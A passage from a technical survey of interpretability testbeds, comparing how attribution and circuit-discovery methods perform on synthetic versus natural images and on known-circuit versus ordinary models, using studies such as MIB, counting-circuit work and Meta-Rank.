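In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) studied a task in which a VLM sees several coloured shapes and a caption describing all but one of them, and has to describe the one left over. This requires both the image and the caption, so the task is closer to a × b than to max(a, b). They tested only Qwen2-VL-7B.

They patched the outputs of attention heads at the last position, using 50 samples for each of two conditions. When they swapped the positions of two objects, they found heads in layers 18 to 21 that compute the missing object's position, mainly by attending to the caption. When they changed the missing object's colour and shape, they found heads in layers 21 to 27 that use the position to retrieve those features, mainly by attending to the image. A heat map over the image alone would leave out the first step.

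In a simpler task, the researchers changed the keys of the image patches, which are the vectors that attention compares with queries. In layers 21 to 28, they shifted the keys of two objects by the average difference between the objects' positions. The model then gave the other object's colour, with an effectiveness of 93% to 99%.

The same mechanism helps to explain errors. With 16 objects that shared colours and shapes, accuracy was 59%, compared with 79% when the objects were more distinct. Replacing the position information at the last token with an average from the easier images raised accuracy from 59% to 70%.

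Here, changing a few patches on the objects was enough, whereas Cui and colleagues had to exchange whole strips in the same model. One experiment shifts keys in late layers by an average over many images and asks for the colour of a named shape. The other replaces entire vectors with those from a single image and asks for the colour of a neighbour. How compact a mechanism appears can depend on the intervention, so a method that agreed with one experiment could score badly against an answer key based on the other.

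### The same task in pictures and in words

Results from text-only testbeds would carry over to VLMs more easily if a VLM used the same components whether a task came as text or as an image. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) examined whether this happens in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 12B. They built a text version and an image version of each of five tasks: counting objects, arithmetic, naming an object's colour from its position, recalling facts and judging sentiment. In the counting task, the model answers the same question about a list of words or a picture of the objects.

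For each version, the researchers ranked the components by attribution patching with integrated gradients, then kept the smallest circuit with faithfulness above 80%. On average, the circuits contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for images. The researchers divided each circuit into three parts by where in the prompt the components act, and measured how much the two versions overlapped. On their scale, 0% is the overlap expected by chance and 100% is a perfect match.

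| Part of the prompt | Overlap between text and image circuits | After exchanging this part between the circuits |
|---|---|---|
| The data (the image, or the text that replaces it) | Close to 0% | Faithfulness falls to the level of random components |
| The question | 12% | Little change |
| The last position | 38% | Little change |

The image and text circuits overlapped by only 18% on average, but in two of the three parts the different components did nearly the same job. This is a problem for scores based on recovering a known circuit. If a testbed listed the image circuit's question components as the ground truth, a method that returned the text circuit's components would score about 12%, even though those components work almost as well. InterpBench's strictness loss is meant to prevent this, but an ordinary VLM isn't trained with it, and more than one circuit may be right.

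The true overlap could be higher than 18%. Attribution patching makes errors, and two circuits for the *same* version of a task, found from different prompts, would probably not match perfectly. If several components are interchangeable, the method may have picked different ones for text and images by chance.

Image and text processing differ most clearly in the data parts, and Nikankin and colleagues used this difference to improve the models. The activations of visual tokens come to resemble those of matching words only in later layers, after much of the information has already moved to other positions. They copied these later activations back into earlier layers and ran the model again. Accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 points on average, closing about 32% of the gap with text. The gain ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen on factual recall to 17.8 for Pixtral on sentiment. Doing the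 same with text prompts helped less in about 79% of cases, so the additional computation alone probably doesn't explain most of the benefit. Success on a text-only testbed is therefore weakest as evidence about how a method will handle visual tokens.

### Signals of a correct answer

VLMs may also differ in how widely they spread the same kind of information. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) searched LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B for internal signals that an answer is correct. These signals need not be part of the mechanism that produces the answer.

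Across 3,090 examples, correctness had almost no correlation with how spread out the model's attention was over the image (−0.012) or with how many separate regions it covered (0.001). These results don't support trusting an answer more when attention is focused on one part of the image, as people often do. The attended patches still mattered, since hiding the 30% with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. On yes/no questions about whether an object is present, a probe on a single layer predicted correctness much better than attention did, with an AUROC of 0.956 for LLaVA, 0.971 for Qwen2-VL and 0.738 for PaliGemma.

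The researchers then disabled neurons in the layer where the signal was strongest:

- **LLaVA.** Disabling the five neurons that mattered most to a probe lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%, or by four questions in 200. Disabling five random neurons changed nothing.
- **PaliGemma.** Disabling 1,000 of 2,048 neurons at random lowered accuracy from 97% to 96%, on 100 questions.
- **Qwen2-VL.** Disabling 2,000 of 3,584 neurons at random raised accuracy from 55% to 57%, also on 100 questions.

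Mann and colleagues conclude that LLaVA concentrates the signal in a fragile late bottleneck, while PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL spread it widely. The PaliGemma result is fairly convincing because the model's accuracy had a lot of room to fall. The LLaVA evidence comes from four questions, and Qwen2-VL may have been close to guessing before any intervention. One figure also shows an average effect of about 30% for single neurons, which conflicts with the statement in the text that none of the top five changed accuracy by more than 0.5 points. If the contrast is real, a method that returns a short list of neurons could do well on a testbed built from LLaVA and fail on one built from PaliGemma.

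### Compact mechanisms and testbeds with several routes

Some mechanisms that combine image and text appear compact. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines images in which an object's colour contradicts what the VLM has learned about it. The model follows the image by default, and only 2.5% to 4.8% of its attention heads are causally necessary for bringing in the stored knowledge. In a model with 1,152 heads, that would be about 29 to 55. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) also traces such conflicts to a small set of heads in the upper layers. Damianos and colleagues found that nouns and adjectives in the individual captions they traced also depended on a few image regions.

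The location of the intervention may explain part of this. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* and *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) both intervene at the last position. The latter multiplies the output of one head at a time by a factor between −10 and 10. Everything that affects the answer has to reach the last position, so a mechanism is likely to be least spread out there. Cui and colleagues found order information across whole strips of visual tokens, yet replacing a single vector at the last position was enough to change which object the model chose. A testbed that plants a mechanism in a few heads at the last position may be realistic for that stage but not for the visual tokens.

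Testbed builders can also plant several routes to the answer. *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* (2025) generates data with a preset relationship between two modalities. In some examples both modalities carry the answer, in others noise replaces one of them, and in still others an XOR-like rule makes both necessary. Synthetic Multimodal MNIST has no task in which the image and the text are each enough alone. Adding one would show whether a method that performs best when only the image matters also performs best when the text could replace the image.

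As with a single planted cue, a model may not use every route to the answer that its training data offers. A VLM trained on photographs with matching captions could learn to read the captions and ignore the photographs. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023) treats the relationships between modalities as properties of the data, independent of any trained model. In its comparison, existing models had more trouble learning from data that required both modalities than from data in which both carried the same information.

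Networks trained on the same task can learn different strategies. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer to find the item that belongs to a shape of a given colour. After training on text, the network relied almost entirely on position in the sequence. After further training with images of the shapes, it mostly matched them by content, and it continued to do so when text was reintroduced. Its accuracy on text with more shapes than it had seen in training rose from 37.2% to 69.5%. The strategy also varied with the image encoder and the random starting weights. Buzeta and colleagues could tell the strategies apart only by patching between pairs of inputs for which the strategies would give different answers. A testbed builder would have to run a similar check on every network.

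## Synthetic images and natural photographs

Most visual testbeds use generated images because their builders need to know exactly what each image contains. SMERF, for instance, puts letters and boxes on a black background. A photograph of a kitchen has texture and clutter, and its objects vary in size and partly hide one another. Certain objects also tend to appear together. Kettles often stand on stoves, so a stove is evidence that the blurred metal object on top of it is a kettle.

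Testbed builders can add most of the missing features of natural photographs to synthetic images and still know the ground truth. For example, they can draw shapes of any size on busy backgrounds. The exception is context that helps to predict an object. If a stove in the image makes a kettle more likely, nobody knows how much a trained model relies on the stove to identify the kettle.

### Scoring a heat map against the object

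Suppose a VLM captions the kitchen photograph and draws 60% of its evidence for the word "kettle" from the kettle and 40% from the stove. A researcher draws a mask around the kettle and scores each heat map by the share of its highlight that falls inside it. A faithful map scores 0.6, while a map that marks only the kettle, regardless of what the model used, scores 1.0.

| Image | Source of the model's evidence | Mask | Faithful map | Map that always marks the kettle |
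|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated kettle on random clutter | Kettle 100% | Kettle | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Photograph | Kettle 60%, stove 40% | Kettle | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Photograph with a planted corner mark | Mark 100% | Mark | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The two maps score the same on the generated image, so a researcher who tests only there can't tell a faithful method from an object detector. On the photograph, the object detector scores higher. A researcher can separate the two by planting the deciding cue away from the object, as the last row shows and as Hasić and colleagues did with their corner mark and hospital marker.

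### Shapes on crowded backgrounds

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) studies image classifiers on cluttered synthetic images, mainly using class activation maps (CAMs), which are heat maps computed from the activations of a chosen layer. The images show circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded *Where's Waldo?* illustrations. The shapes' colour, rotation, size and position are random, and some shapes are very small. Every class has the same mix of backgrounds, so the background gives no clue to the class. The test backgrounds are new to the model.

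Four classifiers reached about 99% accuracy on these images. The researchers infer that the classifiers rely on the shape alone, so a correct map should match the shape's mask. It is reasonable to rule out distant parts of the background. But as with SMERF's boxes, a classifier may use only part of the shape, such as a single corner, and a faithful map would then match the mask poorly.

The researchers used the testbed to rank evaluation metrics, not attribution methods. They ran ten attribution methods on each classifier and measured how closely the maps matched the masks. They then checked which metrics agreed with those results without having access to the masks:

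- **Average Drop** multiplies the image by the map and measures how much confidence the classifier loses. It agreed least with the masks. A map with the value 0.5 almost everywhere did about as well as real methods, probably because it only dims the picture.
- **ROAD** removes pixels in order of importance and fills the gaps by blending in their surroundings. It compares the effect of removing the highest-ranked pixels with that of removing the lowest-ranked ones.
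- **ARCC**, the researchers' own metric, combines ROAD with a reward for compact maps and a reward for maps that stay similar when recomputed on the highlighted part of the image. It agreed best with the masks. On FunnyBirds, a testbed of generated birds with removable parts, ROAD did about as well.

Domeniconi and colleagues then used ARCC to score the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which have no ground truth. The table gives average scores for five of the ten methods; higher is better.

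| Method | VGG11 | ResNet18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 0.28 | **0.52** | 0.30 | **0.58** |
| ScoreCAM | 0.24 | 0.37 | **0.41** | 0.34 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| DeepLift | **0.54** | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The bold scores are also the highest among all ten methods in their standard form. DeepLift ranked first on VGG11 and last on Swin-Tiny for the same task. A ranking of methods can therefore change with the network even when the images stay the same.

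These scores also depend on whether ARCC works as well on photographs as it does on the testbed. Rewarding compact maps makes sense when the right answer is a small shape and the background is irrelevant. On the kitchen photograph, it would penalize a faithful map that included the stove. RefineCAM, a method from the same study, may benefit from the reward for compactness because it multiplies maps from several layers, so only the pixels that all of them highlight stay bright. It achieved the best score on three of the four networks.

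### Removing part of an image

Researchers can avoid drawing a mask by changing the image and measuring the effect on the model. In a deletion test, they replace the pixels that a map ranks highest and check how far the answer's score falls. In an insertion test, they start from a baseline image, such as a plain grey one, and restore the highest-ranked pixels. If s is the log-probability of the word "kettle" and q is the share of pixels replaced or restored, the scores are:

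- deletion: s(photograph) − s(photograph with the top q replaced by the baseline)
- insertion: s(baseline with the top q restored) − s(baseline)

In a generated image of dots, painting one dot white produces another valid image from the same dataset, with one dot fewer. But blanking out a kettle in a photograph leaves a grey hole unlike almost anything in the model's training data. If the model then gives the word "kettle" a lower probability, the cause may be the missing kettle or the strangeness of the altered image. A kettle-shaped hole can also reveal what was removed.

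In *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used both tests on VLMs that caption COCO photographs. They kept the preceding words of the caption fixed and rescored one object word at a time. Their main results cover only 10%, 20% and 30% of the pixels, although they also plot the full range. They argue that a small change has a roughly proportional effect on the score, whereas large masks and unnatural images can dominate the result.

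This argument supports small deletions better than small insertions. Insertion starts from the baseline, so when a researcher restores 10% of the photograph's pixels, the other 90% still come from the baseline. The resulting image is as unnatural as a photograph with 90% of its pixels deleted.

The next table compares three methods that score visual tokens by how strongly their activations point to the word. ERCR, the method Liang and colleagues propose, averages maps from several resized copies of the image and subtracts a pattern estimated from the preceding words. The table also shows how well each method's maps overlapped with human-drawn object masks.

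| Model | Method | Overlap with object | Deletion, 10% of pixels | Insertion, 10% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | CAM | 21.2% | 0.87 | 1.79 |
| | TAM | 27.4% | 0.94 | 2.00 |
| | ERCR | 29.4% | 1.21 | 2.21 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | CAM | 14.6% | 0.12 | 1.22 |
| | TAM | 20.0% | 1.07 | 2.79 |
| | ERCR | 32.2% | 1.24 | 3.02 |

A deletion score of 1.21 means that the word's probability fell to about 30% of its original value. The methods rank in the same order on all three measures, and the perturbation tests give the same order for the other two InternVL models. On these photographs, object masks therefore ranked the methods the same way as intervening on the image did, which somewhat supports the ranking claim. The agreement covers only three related methods, and Liang and colleagues scored LLaVA-1.5 only with masks.

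Overlap with the object masks was a poor guide to the size of the differences in deletion. ERCR's advantage over TAM in overlap is much larger on InternVL2.5-8B (12 points) than on Qwen2-VL-2B (2 points), but its advantage in deletion is smaller. Even the best overlap score in the table is less than a third. Some of the shortfall may be error and some may be context that the model uses, but the overlap score doesn't separate the two.

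### Pairs of images that differ in one respect

Activation patching needs a second image that differs from the first only in the relevant fact. A few lines of code are enough to produce one for a generated image. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) fixed the random seed of their image generator so they could change the number of dots from three to five while preserving the layout. Cui and colleagues had no such pairs for their COCO photographs. Removing a kettle from a photograph, for example, also requires removing its shadow and its reflection in the stove.

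An easier alternative is to add random noise until the model no longer recognises the kettle, but noise alters every patch. If copying an activation from the clean run restores the word "kettle", that activation may carry information about the kettle, or it may only compensate for the noise. An edit that removes the kettle and leaves an ordinary kitchen makes the result easier to interpret.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, used edits of this kind on two vision transformers: a ViT-B image classifier and OpenCLIP, which matches images to text but doesn't generate text. For each class, they took 128 ImageNet photographs from a dataset that pairs each photograph with an edited version, in which a segmentation tool has cut out the object and an inpainting model has filled the gap with plausible background.

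The Vi-CD method searches for a circuit of edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component. Edges in the candidate circuit carry activations from the original photograph, and all other edges carry activations from the edited one. Vi-CD tests the edges one at a time and drops an edge if removing it barely changes the score of the correct class.

On ViT-B, the resulting circuits kept almost all of the accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges. EAP-IG, which relies on integrated gradients, needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy, and EAP, which uses a single gradient, was hardly better than random pruning. Direct intervention had also beaten some gradient-based methods on InterpBench's small text models, so that part of the ranking seems to carry over to photographs. However, the researchers measured accuracy only on images of the target class,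 so a zebra circuit that output "zebra" for every image would also score well. As a partial check, they merged circuits for two classes and found that the result could tell the classes apart.

Inpainting also hides any contribution from the background, which repeats the object-mask problem inside the network. Both versions of a photograph have the same background, so an edge that carries only background information has nearly the same value in both, and Vi-CD drops it. Żukowska and colleagues consider this an advantage because it directs the search towards the object. But a dropped edge still carries background information, because the edited photograph has the same background. If a classifier draws 40% of its evidence for "zebra" from the grass, a circuit that includes only edges that respond to the zebra can still reach full accuracy with help from the grass.

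The circuits also varied with the photographs used to find them. Two circuits for the same class, found from different samples, typically had a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 to 0.8. Jaccard similarity is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. It rose steadily as the researchers increased the number of photographs from 8 to 128. They attribute the remaining variation to redundancy in the network.

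Adding a cue to a photograph is easier than removing an object. Żukowska and colleagues wrote misleading words such as "espresso" on photographs, which can make OpenCLIP name the written word instead of the object. The original photograph serves as an exact counterfactual. They found circuits for these attacks and suppressed the text-related directions along the circuits' edges enough to cut the attacks' success by 90%. When the attack used one large word, this raised accuracy on the attacked photographs from 34.7% to 50.0% and lowered accuracy on clean ones only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing the same number of edges outside the circuit didn't stop the attacks until accuracy had fallen badly. This approach tests a known cue in a natural scene, but it shows only how the model handles the added text.

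### From dots to photographs

Che and colleagues studied how VLMs count, using images of black dots or coloured polygons on a white canvas and photorealistic images of up to ten cats, cars or other familiar things. Some models found the simple images harder. Qwen3-VL-8B counted correctly in 73% of the dot images and 89% of the photorealistic ones, and LLaVA-1.5-7B in 24% and 54%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did slightly better on the dots. An image that looks simple to a person can be unusual for a VLM, so a testbed of plain shapes isn't necessarily an easy first test.

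The researchers used activation patching with 100 pairs of dot images to trace the count through Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Before layer 15 (of 28), patching the visual tokens changed the answer. After that, the visual tokens quickly lost influence and the last prompt token gained it, peaking at layer 23. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B showed the same shift. In LLaVA-1.5-7B the visual tokens also lost influence, but the count didn't pass to the last prompt token, so the route depends on the VLM even when the images are identical.

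They also patched each attention head separately in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 43 of its 784 heads had a clear effect. The three most important are all in layer 26, and the first gives only 3% of its attention to the image. Heads like this one seem to collect a count that earlier layers have computed.

To compare dots with photographs, Che and colleagues needed a method that works without matched pairs. They replaced each head's activation with its average over the dataset and listed the 20 heads whose replacement hurt performance most. The list for dots was highly similar to the list for photographs from PixMo-Count, a counting dataset. Two random lists of 20 would have about 0.5 heads in common on average, so substantial overlap is unlikely to be chance.

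This suggests some components found on dots also matter for photographs. But the overlap may come mainly from late heads that produce number words, and such heads would matter for any counting task, no matter how the model found the objects. The researchers did the layer-by-layer patching only on dots, so the handover itself is unconfirmed on photographs.

They also trained the models on 8,000 images of dots and polygons, while directing attention in the layers their analysis picked out to the objects. The table shows counting accuracy before and after this training. PixMo-Count and CountBenchQA contain real images.

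| Model | Dots | Photorealistic images | PixMo-Count | CountBenchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.1% → 89.2% | 73.5% → 84.8% | 58.8% → 64.2% | 80.4% → 82.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.2% → 95.4% | 88.8% → 91.2% | 58.8% → 67.0% | 88.0% → 90.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 24.1% → 75.3% | 54.3% → 60.1% | 31.9% → 32.6% | 42.2% → 47.9% |

Every score improved, so what the models learned from simple shapes helped somewhat on real images. However, larger gains on dots did not reliably lead to larger gains elsewhere. LLaVA improved by 51 points on dots but by less than one point on PixMo-Count, while the Qwen models improved much less on dots and more on PixMo-Count.

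Better counting alone doesn't show that the explanation was right. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images, which required no knowledge of the circuit, produced slightly more than half of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's total gain on PixMo-Count, raising accuracy to 61.7%. The rest came from interventions based on the analysis. This is some evidence that the analysis had found useful layers and heads, but it doesn't test whether they play the roles the analysis assigned to them.

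### Go boards and a pretrained model

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small VLM from scratch to count black stones on a 19 × 19 Go board. White stones serve as distractors, so the model can't rely on the total number of stones. The vision encoder and language model each have two layers. During training, the model counted up to 99 characters in text but never more than 49 stones in images.

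The model counted items in text perfectly up to 99. On images, it counted perfectly up to 49 stones, but its accuracy dropped to zero from 50. Pang and colleagues trained a probe to detect a black stone at each visual token, using only boards with up to 49 stones. Adding up the probe's detections gave the correct count even on boards with 120. The model could also judge whether a board and a piece of text contained the same number of items, with over 70% accuracy between 50 and 99. They conclude that the model detects the stones and has some representation of their quantity, but can't turn an unfamiliar visual quantity into a number word.

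They supported the probe with an intervention. On boards within the training range, masking the representations of one to five stones that the probe had detected lowered the model's answer by exactly the number masked. A test this precise is possible because each stone fills exactly one image patch, which also makes the probe's task unusually easy. Che and colleagues warn that on simple synthetic images a linear probe can count with over 99% accuracy before the VLM has processed the input. The probe's success is therefore weak evidence about whether a VLM can pick out overlapping objects in a photograph.

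Pang and colleagues then examined one pretrained model, Qwen3-VL-32B, because other open models couldn't reliably count even ten stones. They report that its main failure was the same. It made minor errors in seeing the stones and comparing quantities, but the large errors arose when it converted the quantity into a number.

The diagnosis from a tiny model thus also held for one with 32 billion parameters, which supports using small models to generate hypotheses about larger ones. But the images given to Qwen3-VL were also Go boards, reduced to 6 × 6 squares with at most 20 black stones, so the result does not show whether the diagnosis holds for natural images. On photographs, where objects overlap and cross the borders between patches, seeing the objects could be the harder step. The two tests also differed in that the small model failed at a limit the researchers had set, while Qwen3-VL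 has no known limit of this kind and wrote out its reasoning before answering.

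## Whether testbed results agree with results on ordinary models

To test directly whether a testbed predicts results on ordinary models, researchers can run the same methods on both and compare the rankings. On the testbed, they score each method by how well it recovers the planted mechanism. Ordinary models have no planted mechanism, so researchers use a substitute score, usually some measure of faithfulness. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, call faithfulness metrics proxies because nobody knows the true circuit.

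A poor substitute can hide real agreement. Suppose the true order of four methods on an ordinary model is A, B, C, D. The testbed gives exactly that order, but the substitute swaps A with B and C with D. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders match. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. Every d is 1 or −1, so ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6, which makes a perfect testbed look mediocre. Conversely, if both scores increase with something irrelevant, such as how compact the heat maps are, the rankings will agree even if neither reflects what the model computes.

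### Scoring circuits without knowing the right one

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that scores methods on both ordinary language models and a model with a known circuit. All of these models process only text. The ordinary ones are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues trained the model with the known circuit, following InterpBench, to pick the right name in a sentence about two people. They score a method on that model by its AUROC over edges.

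On the ordinary models they use a faithfulness ratio. They keep the circuit's edges intact and replace everything else with activations from a counterfactual input, which here is a similar sentence with different names. Let m be the network's preference for the correct name over the counterfactual one, N the full network and ∅ the network with everything replaced. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

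f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

If the full network scores the correct name 4 higher than the other name, the fully replaced network scores it 4 lower, and the circuit scores it 2 higher, then f = (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75.

Most methods rank edges and leave the researcher to decide how many to keep. To stop that choice from affecting the comparison, Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and combine the results in two ways. With k as the share of edges kept, they define the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) as

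CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

A high CPR means the method finds components that help the model answer correctly. A CMD near 0 means its circuits behave like the full model, including any components that work against the correct answer. If a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5 at half of the sizes and 1.5 at the other half, its CPR is 1, the same as if every circuit matched the model exactly. Its CMD is 0.5, whereas an exact match would give 0.

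Both integrals weight every percentage point of circuit size equally, so circuits with more than half of the edges account for half of the score, and circuits small enough for a person to read account for almost none. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to 2% of the edges and everything from 5% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.03, which is the score of four of the ten methods on GPT-2.

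### One known circuit and four language models

The table gives the scores for the name-picking task. For AUROC higher is better, and for CMD lower is better.

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | GPT-2 small (CMD) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (CMD) | Gemma-2 2B (CMD) | Llama-3.1 8B (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
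| EAP, learned values | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | – | – |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| EAP, counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| IFR | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| NAP-IG | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| NAP | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

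The three versions of EAP differ in the values they patch in. The two EAP-IG methods average several gradients instead of using one. The two NAP methods score whole components instead of edges. UGS learns which edges it can mask. IFR follows similarities between vectors and doesn't test causal effects.

Seven methods have scores on every model. For Gemma-2, their ranks compare as follows, with tied methods sharing the average rank.

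| Method | Rank, known circuit | Rank, Gemma-2 | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| EAP, average values | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| EAP, counterfactual values | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 4.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| IFR | 4.5 | 7 | −2.5 | 6.25 |
| NAP-IG | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| NAP | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 18.5, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 18.5)/(7 × 48) = 0.67. The same calculation, corrected for ties, gives the other correlations.

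| Correlation with the known-circuit ranking | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All methods with both scores | −0.03 (10 methods) | 0.65 (10) | 0.67 (7) | 0.62 (7) |
| The seven methods scored on every model | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

This is moderate agreement at best, and the evidence for it is weak. With seven methods, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Several of the methods are also closely related, so they don't provide seven independent comparisons. On the known circuit, seven of the ten methods score between 0.71 and 0.81, so small changes could reorder them.

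The ordinary models agree with one another much better. Any two of their four CMD rankings of the same seven methods have a correlation between 0.93 and 1. By these figures, GPT-2 small, which has no ground truth, is a better guide to which method will do best on Llama than the model with the known circuit is. However, the ordinary models may agree because they were scored with the same metric or because they had the same kind of training. A CMD score for the model with the known circuit would separate these explanations, but the published results give only its AUROC.

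Some of the disagreement may come from the substitute measure, CMD. EAP does slightly better with average or learned values than with counterfactual ones on the known circuit, but far better with counterfactual values on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues expected the GPT-2 result because CMD also uses counterfactual values, which favours methods that search under the same conditions.

IFR's disagreement between the testbed and ordinary models is harder to explain away. IFR ties with EAP-IG-inputs on the known circuit, so a researcher who tested only on that circuit could have chosen either method. But Mueller and colleagues rate EAP-IG-inputs the best method overall on the ordinary models, while IFR does worse than randomly chosen edges on Gemma-2 and Llama.

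Exact edge patching accounts for most of the difference between the two GPT-2 correlations. It is the best method on GPT-2 but the worst on the known circuit, where it does worse than random edges. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it is slow, which may have lowered its score. They also note that testing edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together. The method did poorly on Qwen too, so including it also lowers the agreement between two ordinary models. With all ten methods, the correlation between GPT-2 and Qwen is only 0.47.

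EAP-IG-activations, the winner on the known circuit, was also a good choice for the planted task on ordinary models. It has the best CMD, or ties for it, on three of them and comes within 0.01 of the best on GPT-2. It was not a good choice for school science questions, which are a more realistic task. On the easier set of questions, its CMD on Llama is 0.30, compared with 0.11 for both EAP-IG-inputs and EAP with counterfactual values.

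### What the 2025 shared task added

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition to improve on MIB's results. Three teams submitted eight circuit methods. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods and raised the best CPR on the name-picking task from 2.30 to 2.43 for GPT-2 and from 1.63 to 1.88 for Qwen. Another removed edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. This method matched or came close to the best CMD on most tasks, but it did worse with Llama on multiple-choice questions, where its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the best earlier method.

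The third team's method traces whole paths through the network. Its CMD was 0.02 on GPT-2, as good as any method's, but 0.57 on Qwen, not far from the score for random edges. Exact edge patching had shown the same pattern. GPT-2 small may therefore be a poor guide to how methods that intervene exactly perform on larger models, even though gradient-based methods rank in much the same order on both.

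The competition improved results on ordinary models, but none of the submissions has a score on the known circuit, so they add no evidence about whether the two rankings agree.

How well the testbed appears to predict results on an ordinary model can depend heavily on the measure of faithfulness. On both Gemma-2 and Llama, six of the methods with an AUROC also have CMD and CPR scores for the name-picking task. On Gemma-2, the methods' ranking on the known circuit has a correlation of 0.77 with their CMD ranking but only 0.31 with their CPR ranking. On Llama, the correlations are 0.70 and 0.66.

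### Image classifiers that disagree with one another

A testbed can't match the ranking of attribution methods on ordinary models if those models don't share a ranking. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports this lack of a shared ranking as its main finding for image classifiers. Its benchmark, Meta-Rank, compares eight attribution methods across six convolutional network designs and four datasets, which contain satellite images, food, scenes and the everyday objects of ImageNet.

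The substitute score here comes from deletion tests. One protocol removes the highest-ranked pixels first and scores a fast drop in accuracy as better, while the other removes the lowest-ranked first and scores a slow drop as better. Duan and colleagues ranked the methods in 26 combinations of network, dataset and protocol. They then calculated Spearman correlations for a subset of three networks and three datasets, and counted those above 0.8 as strong.

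| What changed | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| The removal protocol | 0 of 9 |

Guided backpropagation did very well on a VGG-19 network trained on ImageNet but came third from last on a VGG-19 trained on food. The ROAD metric, which Domeniconi and colleagues also used, was supposed to make rankings more consistent, but it produced no strong correlations either in the four combinations that Duan and colleagues tried.

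The rankings were stable within a single training run. For a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, the order of the methods was almost the same after 100 or 150 epochs as after 200, and only slightly different after 50. The instability across networks and datasets therefore isn't just noise in the scores. The rankings seem to reflect real properties of each combination of network and data, but they don't carry over to other combinations.

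Duan and colleagues tested older networks and left out vision transformers because most of the eight methods don't apply to them directly. The newer comparison by Domeniconi and colleagues included a transformer and supports the same conclusion.

Duan and colleagues also combined all 26 rankings into one leaderboard, based on how often each method beats each of the others. Input×Gradient comes first on these ordinary classifiers. But it did badly when Hasić and colleagues tested it on a VLM with planted cues, where the correct explanation is known. It usually credited the image even when the text decided the answer. The two studies used different networks and compared Input×Gradient with different methods, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Pixel removal may be a poor test of faithfulness, or Input×Gradient may work on convolutional networks but not on VLMs.

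### Predicting a planted rule

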